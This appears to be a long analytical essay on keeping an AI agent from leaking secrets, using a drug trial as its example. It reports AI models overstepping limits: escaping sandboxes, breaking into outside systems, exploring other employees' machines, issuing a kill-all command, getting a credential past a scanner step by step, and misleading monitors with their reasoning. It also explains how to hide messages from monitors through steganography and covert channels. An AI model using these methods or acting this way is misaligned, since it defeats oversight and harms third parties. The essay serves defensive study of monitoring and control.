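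Odersky and colleagues also compared TACIT with CaMeL, an earlier defense that tracks labels on data while a program runs. They call the two systems comparably useful, but the results varied widely. With OpenAI's o4-mini on office tasks, TACIT completed 53% and CaMeL 81%. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on travel tasks, TACIT completed 64% and CaMeL 1%. A company would have to test a design on its own work to know how much usefulness it would lose.

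TACIT's reusable core is about 1,000 lines of code, and each new kind of work adds a few hundred. The drug company would also have to label its files correctly and keep the labels up to date, which is probably more work than writing the software. For example, a nurse's note might mention a side effect that only the drug causes, which reveals the patient's treatment even though the note isn't part of the placebo list. If the company labels the note as ordinary text, the compiler will let the model read and send it.

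If every draft takes the strictest label of anything that went into it, most drafts end up classified, and staff have to release them one by one. Preventing hijacking creates a similar burden, because an agent that pays invoices has to act on the amount an outsider wrote. Dongol (2026), in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, points out that somebody would have to write exceptions for each new task, since the model chooses its behavior anew each time.

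Dongol instead compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent that follows the same plan and reads the same kinds of text but never obeys instructions in it. If the agent changes the payee because an invoice tells it to, it passes, because the attacker could have made the reference do the same by writing a different name in the payee field. If the agent makes an additional payment or deletes an email because the invoice tells it to, it fails, because no invoice would make the reference do that. Dongol has machine-checked proofs of the method, which doesn't require writing a policy for each task. But the method doesn't count a weakness as a failure if the reference shares it, so the company still has to get the plan right.

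With inner controls, the company also has to trust much more than a small gate at the exit. It has to rely on the login system, the decision points, the labels, every tool that enforces them and, in TACIT, a compiler and a second language model. Some failures would do less damage than a broken gate, which exposes everything the model can read. A wrong permission on one file, for example, exposes only that file. But a fault in the compiler or the decision point could be as serious, and both are far larger programs to test than the gate.

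The company can combine the inner controls with a monitor at the exit. Alpay and Alpay derive a limit for an agent's actions that works for letters too. The chance that a forbidden item gets out is at most

*r*(*q* + (1 − *q*)*δ*),

where *q* is now the chance that the inner controls leave the secret where the model can see it, *δ* is the chance that the model produces it without having seen it, and *r* is the chance that the monitor misses it. If the labels fail for one letter in 100, the model never produces a secret it hasn't seen, and the monitor misses a fifth of leaks, at most 2 letters in 1,000 will leak. For a message hidden in the wording, *r* may be close to 1, and then almost all the protection comes from keeping the secret away from the model.

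## Does everything that leaves pass the monitor?

In Alpay and Alpay's formula, *r* is the chance that the monitor misses a forbidden item, which assumes that the item passes in front of the monitor at all. If a share *u* of leaks goes out some other way, the chance that a leak gets past the exit is

*u* + (1 − *u*)*r*.

Suppose the monitor misses a fifth of the leaks it reads, and a tenth of all leaks bypass it. Then 28% of all leaks get out. Even a perfect monitor would not stop the tenth that bypass it. Egress limits and replay have the same weakness, because they too work only on data that reaches them. Complete mediation means that *u*, the share of leaks that bypass the monitor, is zero.

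### Why nobody can list every exit

Lampson thought a trustworthy supervisor would have to list every possible channel and block each one. The list is finite, but he doubted that there was any rigorous way to complete it for even a moderately complex system. The examples in his 1973 note were only the channels he had been able to think of.

A mathematical proof doesn't solve this, because it covers only the channels its author put into the model. Millen recalls proving that an experimental security kernel, the core of an operating system for handling secret data, satisfied its formal security policy. At a meeting soon afterward, the kernel's designer explained how a secret process could still signal to a less secret one by using up the disk quota.

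A company may also find a channel and leave it open because closing it would slow the system too much. According to Purdue University's lecture, Lipner's 1975 comment on Lampson concluded that closing covert channels seemed to impose a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty", and might be impossible where programs share hardware. To close the timing channels, the system would have to show each program a clock that depended only on that program's own activity. It was unclear whether this could work, because users can also tell the time from outside the system.

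The penalty comes from idle processor time, according to Multicians, a history site about the Multics time-sharing system. To stop programs from signaling through their demand for the processor, the scheduler would have to reserve time slots for the more secret programs and leave the processor idle whenever those programs didn't need it. Another timing channel on Multics could carry short messages about as fast as email.

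The penalty has shrunk since then. *Time Protection* (2018) presents operating-system mechanisms that prevent nearly all sharing of the hardware through which programs could affect each other's timing. On a small kernel called seL4, these mechanisms removed timing channels with little overhead, as far as the hardware of the time allowed. Researchers had already proved that seL4 has no storage channels, but nobody had an equivalent proof for timing channels when *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) set out a way to build one.

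The drug company can avoid most of this trouble by giving the model a server that no outsider's program shares. The main remaining concern is when the letters go out. Suppose the model can delay a letter by any whole number of seconds up to ten minutes, and an accomplice can see exactly when every letter arrives. Each letter's timing could then carry log₂ 600, or about 9 bits, and a day's 200 letters could carry about 1,850 bits, which is nearly the whole placebo list. An accomplice at one hospital would see far less. The gate can remove almost all of this leak by releasing letters in batches at fixed times, although the hospitals would have to wait a little longer for them. The company can only take such precautions for channels it has thought of.

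### Two escapes from OpenAI's sandboxes

In practice, trouble has come from more ordinary exits than processor timing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose restrictions should have blocked access to the outside. The model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions asked entrants to post on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions. After about an hour of trying, it got past the sandbox's restrictions and published its results on GitHub.

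OpenAI quickly closed the posting, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

OpenAI assumed that the sandbox blocked outside access, but it did not. Earlier models had given OpenAI little reason to doubt this assumption, because they gave up when they ran into a restriction. Their clean record therefore reflected their lack of persistence as well as the strength of the sandbox, and it became poor evidence once a more persistent model arrived. That model had two conflicting instructions and followed the wrong one, which did not require a hostile aim.

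OpenAI paused access to the model, trained it to remember instructions better over long tasks, and built a monitor that follows the whole trajectory and can pause a session. OpenAI then replayed a small set of tasks where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks, which is a short trial for a model that works slowly and tries repeatedly. Such a monitor can detect an attempt to leave by a route nobody has listed, which a monitor at the exit can't. But it belongs inside the zone, so using it partly concedes the point to people who want the controls there.

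The day after publishing that account, OpenAI (2026) disclosed a more serious case. During tests of hacking ability, its models escaped an environment the company called "highly isolated" and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. They got out through the environment's one permitted connection, which was for installing software packages.

In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) added that agents on separate tasks had been leaving each other messages in a shared internal service since May. In Lampson's terms, the service was a storage channel that nobody had listed. In late May, one team at OpenAI had noticed such messages and forbidden internet access. The leaders who responded to a related outage in early July did not know how much the agents were communicating. The break-in at Hugging Face followed within days.

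### Anthropic's connected test environments

The Hugging Face disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which a Claude model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The security company Irregular had built the test environments. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines were online and neither company knew. Some of the models broke into the systems of real organizations.

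By July 30, Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three such incidents. They involved six runs, four of them against the same organization. In those four, the models obtained passwords and other credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organizations by then, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

The first search, which relied on an AI agent, missed a set of transcripts from machines that were also online. Staff found them in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. One contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic reported it in September, bringing the total to four incidents in seven runs.

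Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is only partly reassuring, because a search that caught half of such incidents would still have a 1 in 16 chance of finding all four, and Anthropic already knew about these four when it designed the search.

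OpenAI's models had to get past a barrier, but these environments had none. The failed assumption was that the environments matched their description. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. In September, it put more of the blame on the models, which had explained away evidence that their targets were real and pursued the task recklessly. This revision matters much more for judging the models than for judging the perimeter, because the connection would have been open whichever model Anthropic had used.

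The incidents are evidence of an unwatched exit, not of a leak from Anthropic, because the tests ran on separate machines with no access to its sensitive systems or customer data. The six runs among 141,006 are those in which a model broke into something, so they don't measure how often a supposedly sealed environment is open. An open connection would have gone undiscovered if the model never tried it.

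### Leaving by an approved address

A company can also lose data even when every message goes through the check. In 2025, Aim Security found a flaw, EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's email and files. An email from an outsider could make the assistant retrieve internal data and send it out, without the user clicking on anything.

Microsoft's rule for this exit allowed certain outgoing requests only to addresses on an approved list. *EchoLeak* (2025) recounts that the data left through an address on that list. The rule checked the request and allowed it, as designed. The failed assumption was that an approved address is a safe destination.

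Matsuoka reports that Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US government's vulnerability database gave it 7.5. Microsoft fixed the flaw and knew of no case of its use against customers. Dongol classes EchoLeak as a breach of confidentiality but not of integrity, because the assistant produced only its usual kind of output. A monitor looking for unusual actions would therefore have had little to notice.

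Approving an address means trusting whatever the service at that address does with the data it receives. Lampson's transitivity rule would require the drug company to confine that service too, but the company's approved list consists of hospitals, which it can't confine. If a hospital's mail system automatically forwards messages to an outside contractor, approving the hospital's address in effect approves the contractor too.

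Matsuoka describes a related flaw, ShadowLeak, in a research agent that OpenAI hosts. Researchers showed that a crafted email could make the agent send out data from a user's inbox. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so the user's company might have found no trace of it in its own logs, even if it monitored every connection on its network. This is another reason for the drug company to run the model on its own machines.

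### Traffic that no monitor reads

Some traffic may also go unmonitored because nobody has installed the monitor there. This was one of the faults in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI was already monitoring the reasoning of models in most of its internal coding work and in many large training runs, but it had not turned those monitors on for the hacking tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. The monitoring it had at the time might have done worse, since OpenAI has improved some of it using what it learned from the incident. OpenAI's March figure of 99.9% coverage was a share of internal coding traffic, so it could be accurate without including these tests at all.

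METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) looked at the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The companies gave METR access to their most capable models and to private information about their monitoring. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission, but could not make it hard to shut down. A company where this could happen can't be sure that its monitor reads everything its agents do.

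According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies' monitoring systems had caught many cases of harmful behavior, but their quality varied. METR researcher David Rein also spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing its safeguards. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), the weaknesses Rein found included very broad permissions and cloud jobs that no monitor covered. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has a section on an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources, as thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

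METR chose its wording to avoid inviting comparisons between the companies and let them redact private information. The companies could also withdraw without announcement before they approved the release of that information. METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor important to its conclusions. The published account is therefore more likely to understate the gaps than to exaggerate them.

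### How far these faults can be fixed

Defenders of the perimeter model can answer that most of these were faults of configuration or coverage, which companies can fix without changing the basic design. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been offline as intended.

The repairs are fairly ordinary. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company's tests had largely relied on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic has since added a classifier that blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person if a model unexpectedly gets internet access. It has asked outside testers to allow only the connection to the model by default, and to verify this before every evaluation. It also wants them to have the model try to escape first, under close supervision and without internet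 access. That last step would help with the problem OpenAI ran into, where earlier models had never tested the sandbox very hard.

Defenders can also point out that Anthropic's work on egress limits made it map its outgoing data, but such a map includes only the places somebody thought to look. In April 2026, Anthropic began another large security effort, which included setting its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. Anthropic says this work missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all".

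In recent tests with its own sandbox software, Anthropic found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find that models had exploited various configuration mistakes, though none of these led to a break-in elsewhere.

The defenders' answer is weaker for OpenAI's second case. OpenAI had tested and validated that sandbox, and the flaws were previously unknown ones in another company's software. OpenAI can fix such a flaw once it is found, but no checklist would have included it beforehand. thezvi, writing about the earlier GitHub posting, argues that a developer whose model finds several surprising ways out should expect smarter models to find many more, even after it has closed the first ones. OpenAI's new network controls are partly consistent with this argument, because OpenAI designed them on the assumption that some component will fail,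 so that one compromised component isn't enough to reach the internet.

The drug company has an easier job than either developer. A model being tested for hacking skills has to run its own code, often for many hours, and is told to break into things. A model that answers hospital letters needs only its connection to the gate, so its server can have fewer programs around it that could contain an unknown flaw. The company still can't prove its list of exits is complete, but it can keep the list short enough for one engineer to check.

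### What would settle the question

Most of the evidence so far comes from companies describing failures they found themselves. Lowenstein's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, a law firm's note to clients, warns that two disclosures in nine days don't establish an industry-wide pattern. They do mean the risk is no longer hypothetical. Nobody can work out *u* from a handful of incidents without knowing how many exits went unused or unnoticed.

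Independent tests of isolation would help most. A tester could pick environments at random from those a company describes as sealed and try to send a harmless marked file out of each. If no file got out of 300 environments, that would be fairly good evidence that fewer than 1% were open, because if 1% were open, a sample of that size would miss them all only about 5% of the time. The tester should draw the sample from network or billing records rather than the security team's list, since environments missing from that list are the most likely to be open. Some attempts should use the most persistent model available, because a weaker one may stop too early.

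Published coverage figures would also help, as long as they include the total traffic, both monitored and unmonitored. A company could report separately on coding agents, training runs, evaluations, cloud jobs and environments that partners run, with separate figures for its strongest models in each category. The figures would be more convincing if an outsider had counted the traffic and the company had no right to withdraw after seeing the count. METR's review of the Anthropic incidents is a partial step toward this. METR has wide access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees can share confidential information with it. The review's initial term is eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it.

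The drug company can run a simpler test itself by shutting the gate for an afternoon, giving the model its usual work along with some marked dummy records, and watching for the markers from outside. Because the gate is shut, any marker that arrives must have left by an exit the company hadn't accounted for.

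## Can the monitor recognise a harmful message?

Even if every message goes through the monitor, it may release a harmful one. A message may hide information that no reader can detect. The monitor may also see everything in a message and misjudge it. Several messages may do harm together even though each is harmless alone.

### Sixteen ways to write one letter

Suppose the model's letter about a warm batch has four places where two wordings are equally natural, such as "discard" and "throw away". The model can then write 2⁴ = 16 versions of the letter that all give the same advice. Its choice of version can carry log₂ 16 = 4 bits, enough to reveal whether each of four patients receives the drug or the placebo. Revealing this for all 2,000 patients would take 500 letters, or two and a half days of the company's mail.

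Whether a monitor could notice depends on how much the hidden message changes the frequency of each version. The cryptographer Christian Cachin turned this idea into a measure of security in 1998. Cachin treated the warden's job as a statistical test. If *P*(*x*) is the probability of letter *x* in ordinary writing, and *Q*(*x*) is its probability when letters carry hidden messages, the measure is the relative entropy

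*D* = Σ *P*(*x*) log₂ (*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)).

*D* is zero if the two sets of probabilities are the same. A monitor that never raises a false alarm misses a hidden message with probability at least 2^−*D*. If *D* is 0.1, the monitor misses at least 93% of hidden messages.

An encrypted message looks like random bits, so if ordinary letters use all 16 versions equally often, letters carrying an encrypted message will too. *D* is then zero, and no monitor can do better than guess. But if the model ordinarily writes "discard" nine times out of ten, a hidden message that uses both wordings equally adds about half a bit to *D* for each such choice. Nobody would notice this in one letter, but a program that compared word counts over a day's mail with the usual frequency would detect it.

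### The 2002 theorem

Cachin's measure allows the warden unlimited computing power. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002), in *Provably Secure Steganography*, asked what a warden with realistic computing power could detect. Their warden knows the hiding method, can collect as many ordinary messages as it likes, and can even choose the text for the sender to hide. It then has to decide whether the messages it receives are ordinary or contain that text. Its advantage is

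|Pr(alarm, given hidden text) − Pr(alarm, given ordinary messages)|,

which is zero for a warden who guesses.

The theorem states that some hiding methods keep this advantage close to zero for every efficient warden. In these methods, the sender chooses among messages it might have sent anyway, and a secret key determines what each choice means. The key controls a pseudorandom function, a calculation whose results look random to anyone without the key. A warden that could distinguish the chosen messages from ordinary ones could also distinguish the function's results from true randomness, which is infeasible if the function is good. Replacing the monitor with a more capable language model therefore wouldn't help unless the new model could break the cryptography.

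The result depends on several assumptions:

- The sender and receiver share a secret key that the warden doesn't have.
- The sender can draw fresh samples of ordinary messages that fit everything sent so far. Hopper and colleagues call this the weakest point of their constructions, because a human sender may not be able to produce independent samples.
- Each block of text contains some randomness, so that no single version has a probability of one half or more.
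- One-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.
- The warden reads messages without altering them.

An intruder who controls the drug company's server fits these assumptions well. The intruder can agree on a key with an accomplice beforehand, and a language model can easily produce fresh samples of ordinary letters, which makes the assumption that looked weakest in 2002 much more plausible now. Replay undermines a different assumption, that an honest server could have sent many different letters. Once the seed is fixed, it could have sent only a few, and ideally only one.

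A hijacked model fits less well, because it has to hide the message while it writes, without a separate program to do the calculations, and the planted instruction has to include the key in text that the company might find. Even if the company finds the instruction, it may not be able to decode the letters, because Hopper and colleagues note that a suitable public-key cipher could replace the shared key. *Public-Key Steganography* (2004) covers the case where the two parties share no secret.

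A faulty model from the supplier could carry a key in its weights, but it would still need the skill to hide messages with that key. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) describes the steganographic abilities of models at the time as nascent. Models have improved since then, so the company shouldn't rely on this limitation for long.

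### What the theorem leaves the defender

If a letter has 16 possible versions, its wording can carry at most four bits, even when the message is undetectable. The company can reduce the number of versions by fixing the greeting, the order of the sections and the standard advice on storage.

In the 2009 journal version of their paper, Hopper and colleagues proved that a sender must be able to produce convincing ordinary messages to hide secret ones securely. A sender that can't imitate the company's normal letters will leave statistical traces, but a monitor still has to find them.

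The theorem also doesn't protect a sender against a warden who rewrites messages. If the warden replaces each message with a fresh, independent one, nothing hidden in the original survives. The drug company can't go that far, because the new letter has to answer the same question. Hopper and colleagues calculate what survives a more limited warden. For any rewritten letter, they add up the probabilities of all the ordinary letters that the warden could have turned into it. If the largest such total is *δ*, no method that has to work against every warden with this limit can reliably send more than

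log₂ (1/*δ*)

bits per letter. In the example, a rewriter that standardizes all four wordings turns all 16 versions into one letter, so *δ* is 1 and nothing survives. If it standardizes only two of them, each rewritten letter could have come from four of the 16 versions. Then *δ* is 4/16 and two bits survive.

The company can also try to keep letters away from anyone who could decode them. If it returns each reply only to the hospital that asked, an outsider will not be able to read it, but an accomplice on that hospital's staff still could.

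### Comparing an informed reader with an uninformed one

Cachin's measure requires a record of ordinary text for comparison. For a language model's reasoning, Anwar and colleagues call this circular, since the company would have to know which texts contain nothing hidden before it could build the record. They propose measuring how much a message helps two readers instead. The "receiver" knows the code, while the "sentinel" is a trusted reader of similar ability who doesn't. Both attempt the same task with and without the message. The steganographic gap is

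(receiver's score with the message − score without it) − (sentinel's score with the message − score without it).

Suppose the task is to guess which patients receive the drug. Without the letter, the receiver and the sentinel both score 50%. With it, the receiver scores 90% and the sentinel 52%, gains of 40 and 2 percentage points, so the gap is 38 points. Dividing the gap by the receiver's gain gives a normalized gap of 0.95, meaning that 95% of the useful information was available only to the receiver.

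The size of the gap depends on how useful the hidden information is, not its length, so even a one-bit secret, such as one patient's treatment, can produce a large gap.

Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on codes they had planted, mostly in models' written reasoning. In one experiment, the receiver saw a model's original reasoning and the sentinel saw a copy with a varying share of the words in a simple cipher. When the sentinel was as capable as the receiver, the normalized gap rose from 0 with every word readable to 1 with none readable. In another experiment, they trained models to use code words for the heads and tails of a coin. The gap was 0.92 when the sentinel had learned none of the code words, 0.29 when it had learned half of them, and about 0 when the receiver and sentinel were the same model. When they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher, the gap grew with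 the number of training examples.

The gap in the coin task narrowed when the sentinel had more time to think, because it decoded some of the code words. A stronger monitor can therefore help against simple codes, though not against the methods in the 2002 theorem. These experiments show that the measure responds sensibly to codes of known strength, but not how often it would find a code that nobody had planted.

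The result also depends on which question the readers are asked. One cipher disguised words but left numbers readable. It produced almost no gap when the readers had to solve the original problem, but a large one when they had to find remarks about being evaluated. The drug company would therefore need a separate test for each secret, because a test about patients' treatments could miss a leak of the interim results.

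Finding a receiver is harder for the company. In the experiments on reasoning, the model that wrote the text was also the receiver. If the company suspects a fault in the weights, it can likewise ask a copy of the model to guess the treatments from a letter, although a hostile model might do badly on purpose. If an intruder and an accomplice hold the key, the company has no informed reader to test and can't calculate the gap.

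### What rewriting removes and damages

Anwar and colleagues also tested how well rewriting removes hidden signals. They trained a model to summarize loan applications and to signal in each summary whether to approve the loan. For each of the six kinds of signal they tried, a reader trained to use it made the right decision every time. Using the applicants' finances alone, the reader could have made the right decision about 70% of the time.

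A language model then rewrote 1,000 summaries for each kind of signal. The mild instructions were to keep all the details and standardize the style. The aggressive instructions were to disrupt every possible hidden signal while preserving the meaning. The table shows how often the trained reader was still right.

| Where the signal was | After mild rewriting | After aggressive rewriting |
|---|---|---|
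| Capital letters in headings | 100% | 61% |
| Style of list | 96% | 74% |
| Choice between two words | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive sentences | 50% | 52% |
| Which risks the summary raised | 100% | 95% |
| Favorable or unfavorable view of the same facts | 100% | 100% |

Random guessing would score about 50%. The third row's score is 38%, and reversing every answer would raise it to 62%, so the low score doesn't mean that rewriting erased the signal.

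Rewriting hardly affected the signals in the last two rows, because they were part of the summary's meaning. A better rewriter would have the same difficulty, since it would also have to preserve what the letter tells the hospital. To remove such a signal, the company would have to decide which facts a letter should contain instead of leaving the choice to the model.

Aggressive rewriting also damaged the content of 16% of the summaries in a sample, according to a language model that compared them with the originals. Mild rewriting damaged about 3%. In one damaged summary, a year's expenses became a month's. In another, "12 years" became "a decade and a half". At those rates, the drug company would damage about 32 of its 200 daily letters with aggressive rewriting and about 6 with mild. A stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes, but somebody would still have to check its work.

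One rewriter did better on the coin task. Anwar and colleagues trained it to close the gap between the two readers without changing the receiver's answer. It nearly closed the gap by making the code words understandable to the sentinel. This would help a defender because the monitor could then judge the content. However, the training used a known code and a receiver who could read it.

A measure that detects private codes does not necessarily detect harm. In another loan experiment, a model conveyed its decision through the tone of its summaries, which an untrained reader understood as well as a trained one. The measure correctly found that the trained reader had no hidden advantage, even though the decision was biased.

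### When the model's reasoning misleads the monitor

Anthropic tested several monitors on records of its evaluation incidents, in which the harmful actions were plainly visible. One offline monitor used Claude Opus 4.8, followed by a second filter. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, it flagged only about 1% of the actions taken by Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, so the monitor treated the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and gave the monitor only the instructions, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

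In another incident, removing the reasoning would have made the monitor less likely to catch the harm. The same monitor would have caught an internal research model, but probably only because the model's reasoning identified the harm the model had caused. The monitor flagged nothing in the instructions, actions or results themselves.

A model's reasoning is therefore more useful as grounds for suspicion than for trust. The drug company could run its monitor on each letter twice, with and without the reasoning, and hold the letter if either run flags it. If each run wrongly flags 1% of harmless letters, the company will hold at most four harmless letters a day.

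People, like the monitor, can trust a model's explanations too much. In September, Anthropic wrote that its July account had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. Its researchers had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of individual actions without the rest of the record. Those copies were much more likely to recognize signs of a real system than the original had been during the incident. More context can make judgment worse if much of it consists of the model's own explanations.

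Other monitors did better. The blocking monitors that Anthropic described in August caught the behavior reliably, but the September report gives no catch rate. Anthropic had also built them recently to detect attempts to leave a sandbox. A classifier in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, checks actions before they run. It would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of the actions in an incident involving Claude Opus 4.7, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic suggests the last figure is low because the research model's run looked too much like the permitted exercise.

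Classifiers that look for hacking in general flagged more than 40% of the turns in each of the three incidents tested. They also flag so much legitimate work that Anthropic doesn't use them in hacking tests, where nearly everything resembles an attack. The drug company's work is much narrower, so it could use a similarly broad rule, such as holding every letter that mentions which treatment a patient receives, whatever reason the model gives for including it.

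Extra context is most useful when the model didn't write it. If a draft claims that the ethics board has approved a disclosure, the monitor should check the board's register, which the model can't edit. Rewriting the draft wouldn't help, because a faithful rewriter would repeat both the claim and the disclosure.

### Harm spread over several steps

A monitor can judge each step reasonably and still miss what the steps do together. OpenAI reported such a case in July 2026, involving the long-running model that had posted its results on GitHub. While working on a problem, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions privately, and it tried to retrieve them from the evaluation's servers. A scanner blocked the first attempt because it contained a login credential. The model then got the credential past the scanner in a series of steps that could each look acceptable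 alone.

The model wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was trying to get around the scanner. A monitor that read those comments could easily have recognised the attempt, but the scanner looked only for a credential.

OpenAI concluded that a monitor should assess what outcome a sequence of actions is working toward, so its new monitor tracks the whole trajectory. When the monitor pauses a session, the user reviews what happened and can let the model continue if the alarm was false.

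OpenAI tested the new safeguards on tasks where the model had previously misbehaved. The results are encouraging, but they don't include a catch rate, and the model may not have repeated the same misbehavior during the test. OpenAI had also designed the safeguards in response to this kind of failure, so the test reveals little about how well they would catch unfamiliar ones.

In one of the misses that OpenAI judged low in severity, the model explored its user's other machines and tried to reach some belonging to other employees, without a good reason. In another, it issued a command to kill every process it had permission to stop. The command did nothing because it timed out, but a reviewer who considered what it would have done might have rated it more severe.

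The drug company faces the same problem with averages. Suppose a hospital asks how much blood pressure fell on average in a group of 20 patients, and the answer is 6 points. A week later, it asks about 19 of the same patients, and the answer is 5. The missing patient's blood pressure must have fallen by

(20 × 6) − (19 × 5) = 25 points,

which may be a strong clue that the patient is receiving the drug. Neither letter identifies anyone, and rewriting them would preserve both averages.

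To catch this, the monitor has to keep a record of what each hospital has already been told. The company sends about 6,000 letters a month, which form about 18 million pairs, and some leaks may need three letters or more. A fixed rule would be more reliable than searching all the combinations. The company could refuse to give an average for any group that differs by only a few patients from one it has already described. Two hospitals could combine their letters, so the rule has to cover all the hospitals together.

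### Testing with planted leaks

The company can measure most of these weaknesses by planting leaks in realistic letters about invented patients. It should also include harmless letters and report how many leaks the monitor misses at a fixed false-positive rate, because a monitor could otherwise score well by flagging nearly everything.

For hidden messages, a low miss rate would show only that the monitor can detect the codes in the test. The 2002 theorem rules out a general guarantee from any such test. Measuring how much of a hidden message survives rewriting would be more useful. A reader who knows the code would try to recover the planted bits from the rewritten letters, and doctors would count the medical errors the rewriter had introduced. This would show whether some amount of rewriting removes enough information without making the letters unsafe.

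The company should test the monitor on visible leaks by showing it the same letter with no explanation, with a neutral explanation and with a persuasive but false one. If the monitor misses more leaks when the explanation is persuasive, it relies on explanations too much. A monitor that catches all of 60 randomly chosen leaks probably misses fewer than 5% of leaks like them.

To test whether the monitor catches harm spread over several steps, the company could divide the same secret among 1, 5, 20 and 100 letters and compare the miss rates. It should run the test with and without showing the monitor the earlier letters, to measure how much the monitor's memory helps. Someone other than the monitor's builders should choose the leaks, since the builders would probably choose kinds they had prepared for.

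## What makes the monitor trustworthy?

Planted leaks show how well a monitor judges letters when it works as intended, but they can't show that it will work that way on real mail. A monitor could pass every test and later release the placebo list because somebody had loosened its rules, or because it has the same fault as the model it watches. The drug company therefore needs other reasons to think the monitor it trusts is trustworthy.

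| Ground for trust | Why it helps | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| People can inspect the monitor completely | They can work out in advance what it will do | It can't judge free prose |
| It is too weak to deceive anyone | It couldn't carry out a hidden plan | It may not understand what a stronger model has written |
| It comes from a different source than the model it watches | The two are less likely to share a fault | The company depends on a second supplier, whose model may be worse |
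| It has passed tests | The company knows roughly how much it misses | Tests cover only the leaks that somebody thought of |
| People check its work | They can catch mistakes that programs repeat | They are slow, get used to false alarms and also see the secrets |

People can inspect the gate and the fixed rules to decide whether to trust them. One such rule holds any letter containing another hospital's patient numbers. If the judge is a language model, trust in it has to be based on something other than inspection.

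A weak monitor is easier to trust but less effective. A small, old model probably couldn't plan a deception across thousands of letters, but it might also lack the medical knowledge to catch a letter that reveals a patient's treatment by mentioning a side effect that only the drug causes. This problem grows each time the company upgrades the untrusted model and keeps the old monitor.

Anthropic measured part of this trade-off in its risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. The monitor ran on an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, in two versions, one that answered immediately and one that reasoned first. On artificial transcripts of dangerous behavior, the immediate version flagged 92% and the reasoning version 100%. A METR tester tried ten moderately difficult strategies for evading the monitor. The immediate version largely withstood five of them, and the reasoning version scored 7.5, but the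 tester had worked mostly against the immediate version, which biases the comparison in favor of the reasoning version. Reasoning also raised the share of ordinary traffic that the monitor flagged from 0.3% to 1%. Both versions missed nearly all attempts that used the tester's best strategy.

### The exchange over OpenAI's monitor

OpenAI put ability first when it chose GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of its most powerful models, to review its internal coding agents. When an OpenAI researcher shared the work online in March 2026, a reader objected that the company was using its latest AI to monitor itself. The reader suggested that if the model started scheming, it would decide not to report itself. This objection matters because the company is monitoring a model it doesn't trust.

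The researcher agreed that this was a concern and that OpenAI needed to watch for collusion and measure it, but on balance still preferred the most powerful models as the main monitors. Most of the misbehavior OpenAI had seen was an obsession with completing the task, or appearing to complete it. OpenAI also checked every trajectory several times with different monitors, including older models.

This answer works well for the misbehavior OpenAI had seen, since a model obsessed with completing its task has no obvious reason to overlook misconduct when its task is to find it. It is less convincing as an answer to the reader's question, because OpenAI's picture of how its models misbehave comes partly from the monitors whose trustworthiness is in question. If a monitor were hiding misconduct by models like itself, OpenAI's record of misbehavior would look the same. The older models make this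 less likely, since they would all have to overlook the same misconduct.

Older models can also be expensive. One commenter in the discussion said that GPT-4 costs more to run than the GPT-5 models, in reply to another who expected older models to be cheap to add. The same commenter said that the small versions of newer models might have picked up misalignment from the larger models they learn from.

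### Do models go easy on their own work?

A monitor can be lenient without scheming. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether 10 models judged an action differently when it appeared to be their own. Each model rated a piece of code or a tool action that it had just produced in the same conversation, and rated the same item in a new conversation, where it appeared to be a user's submission.

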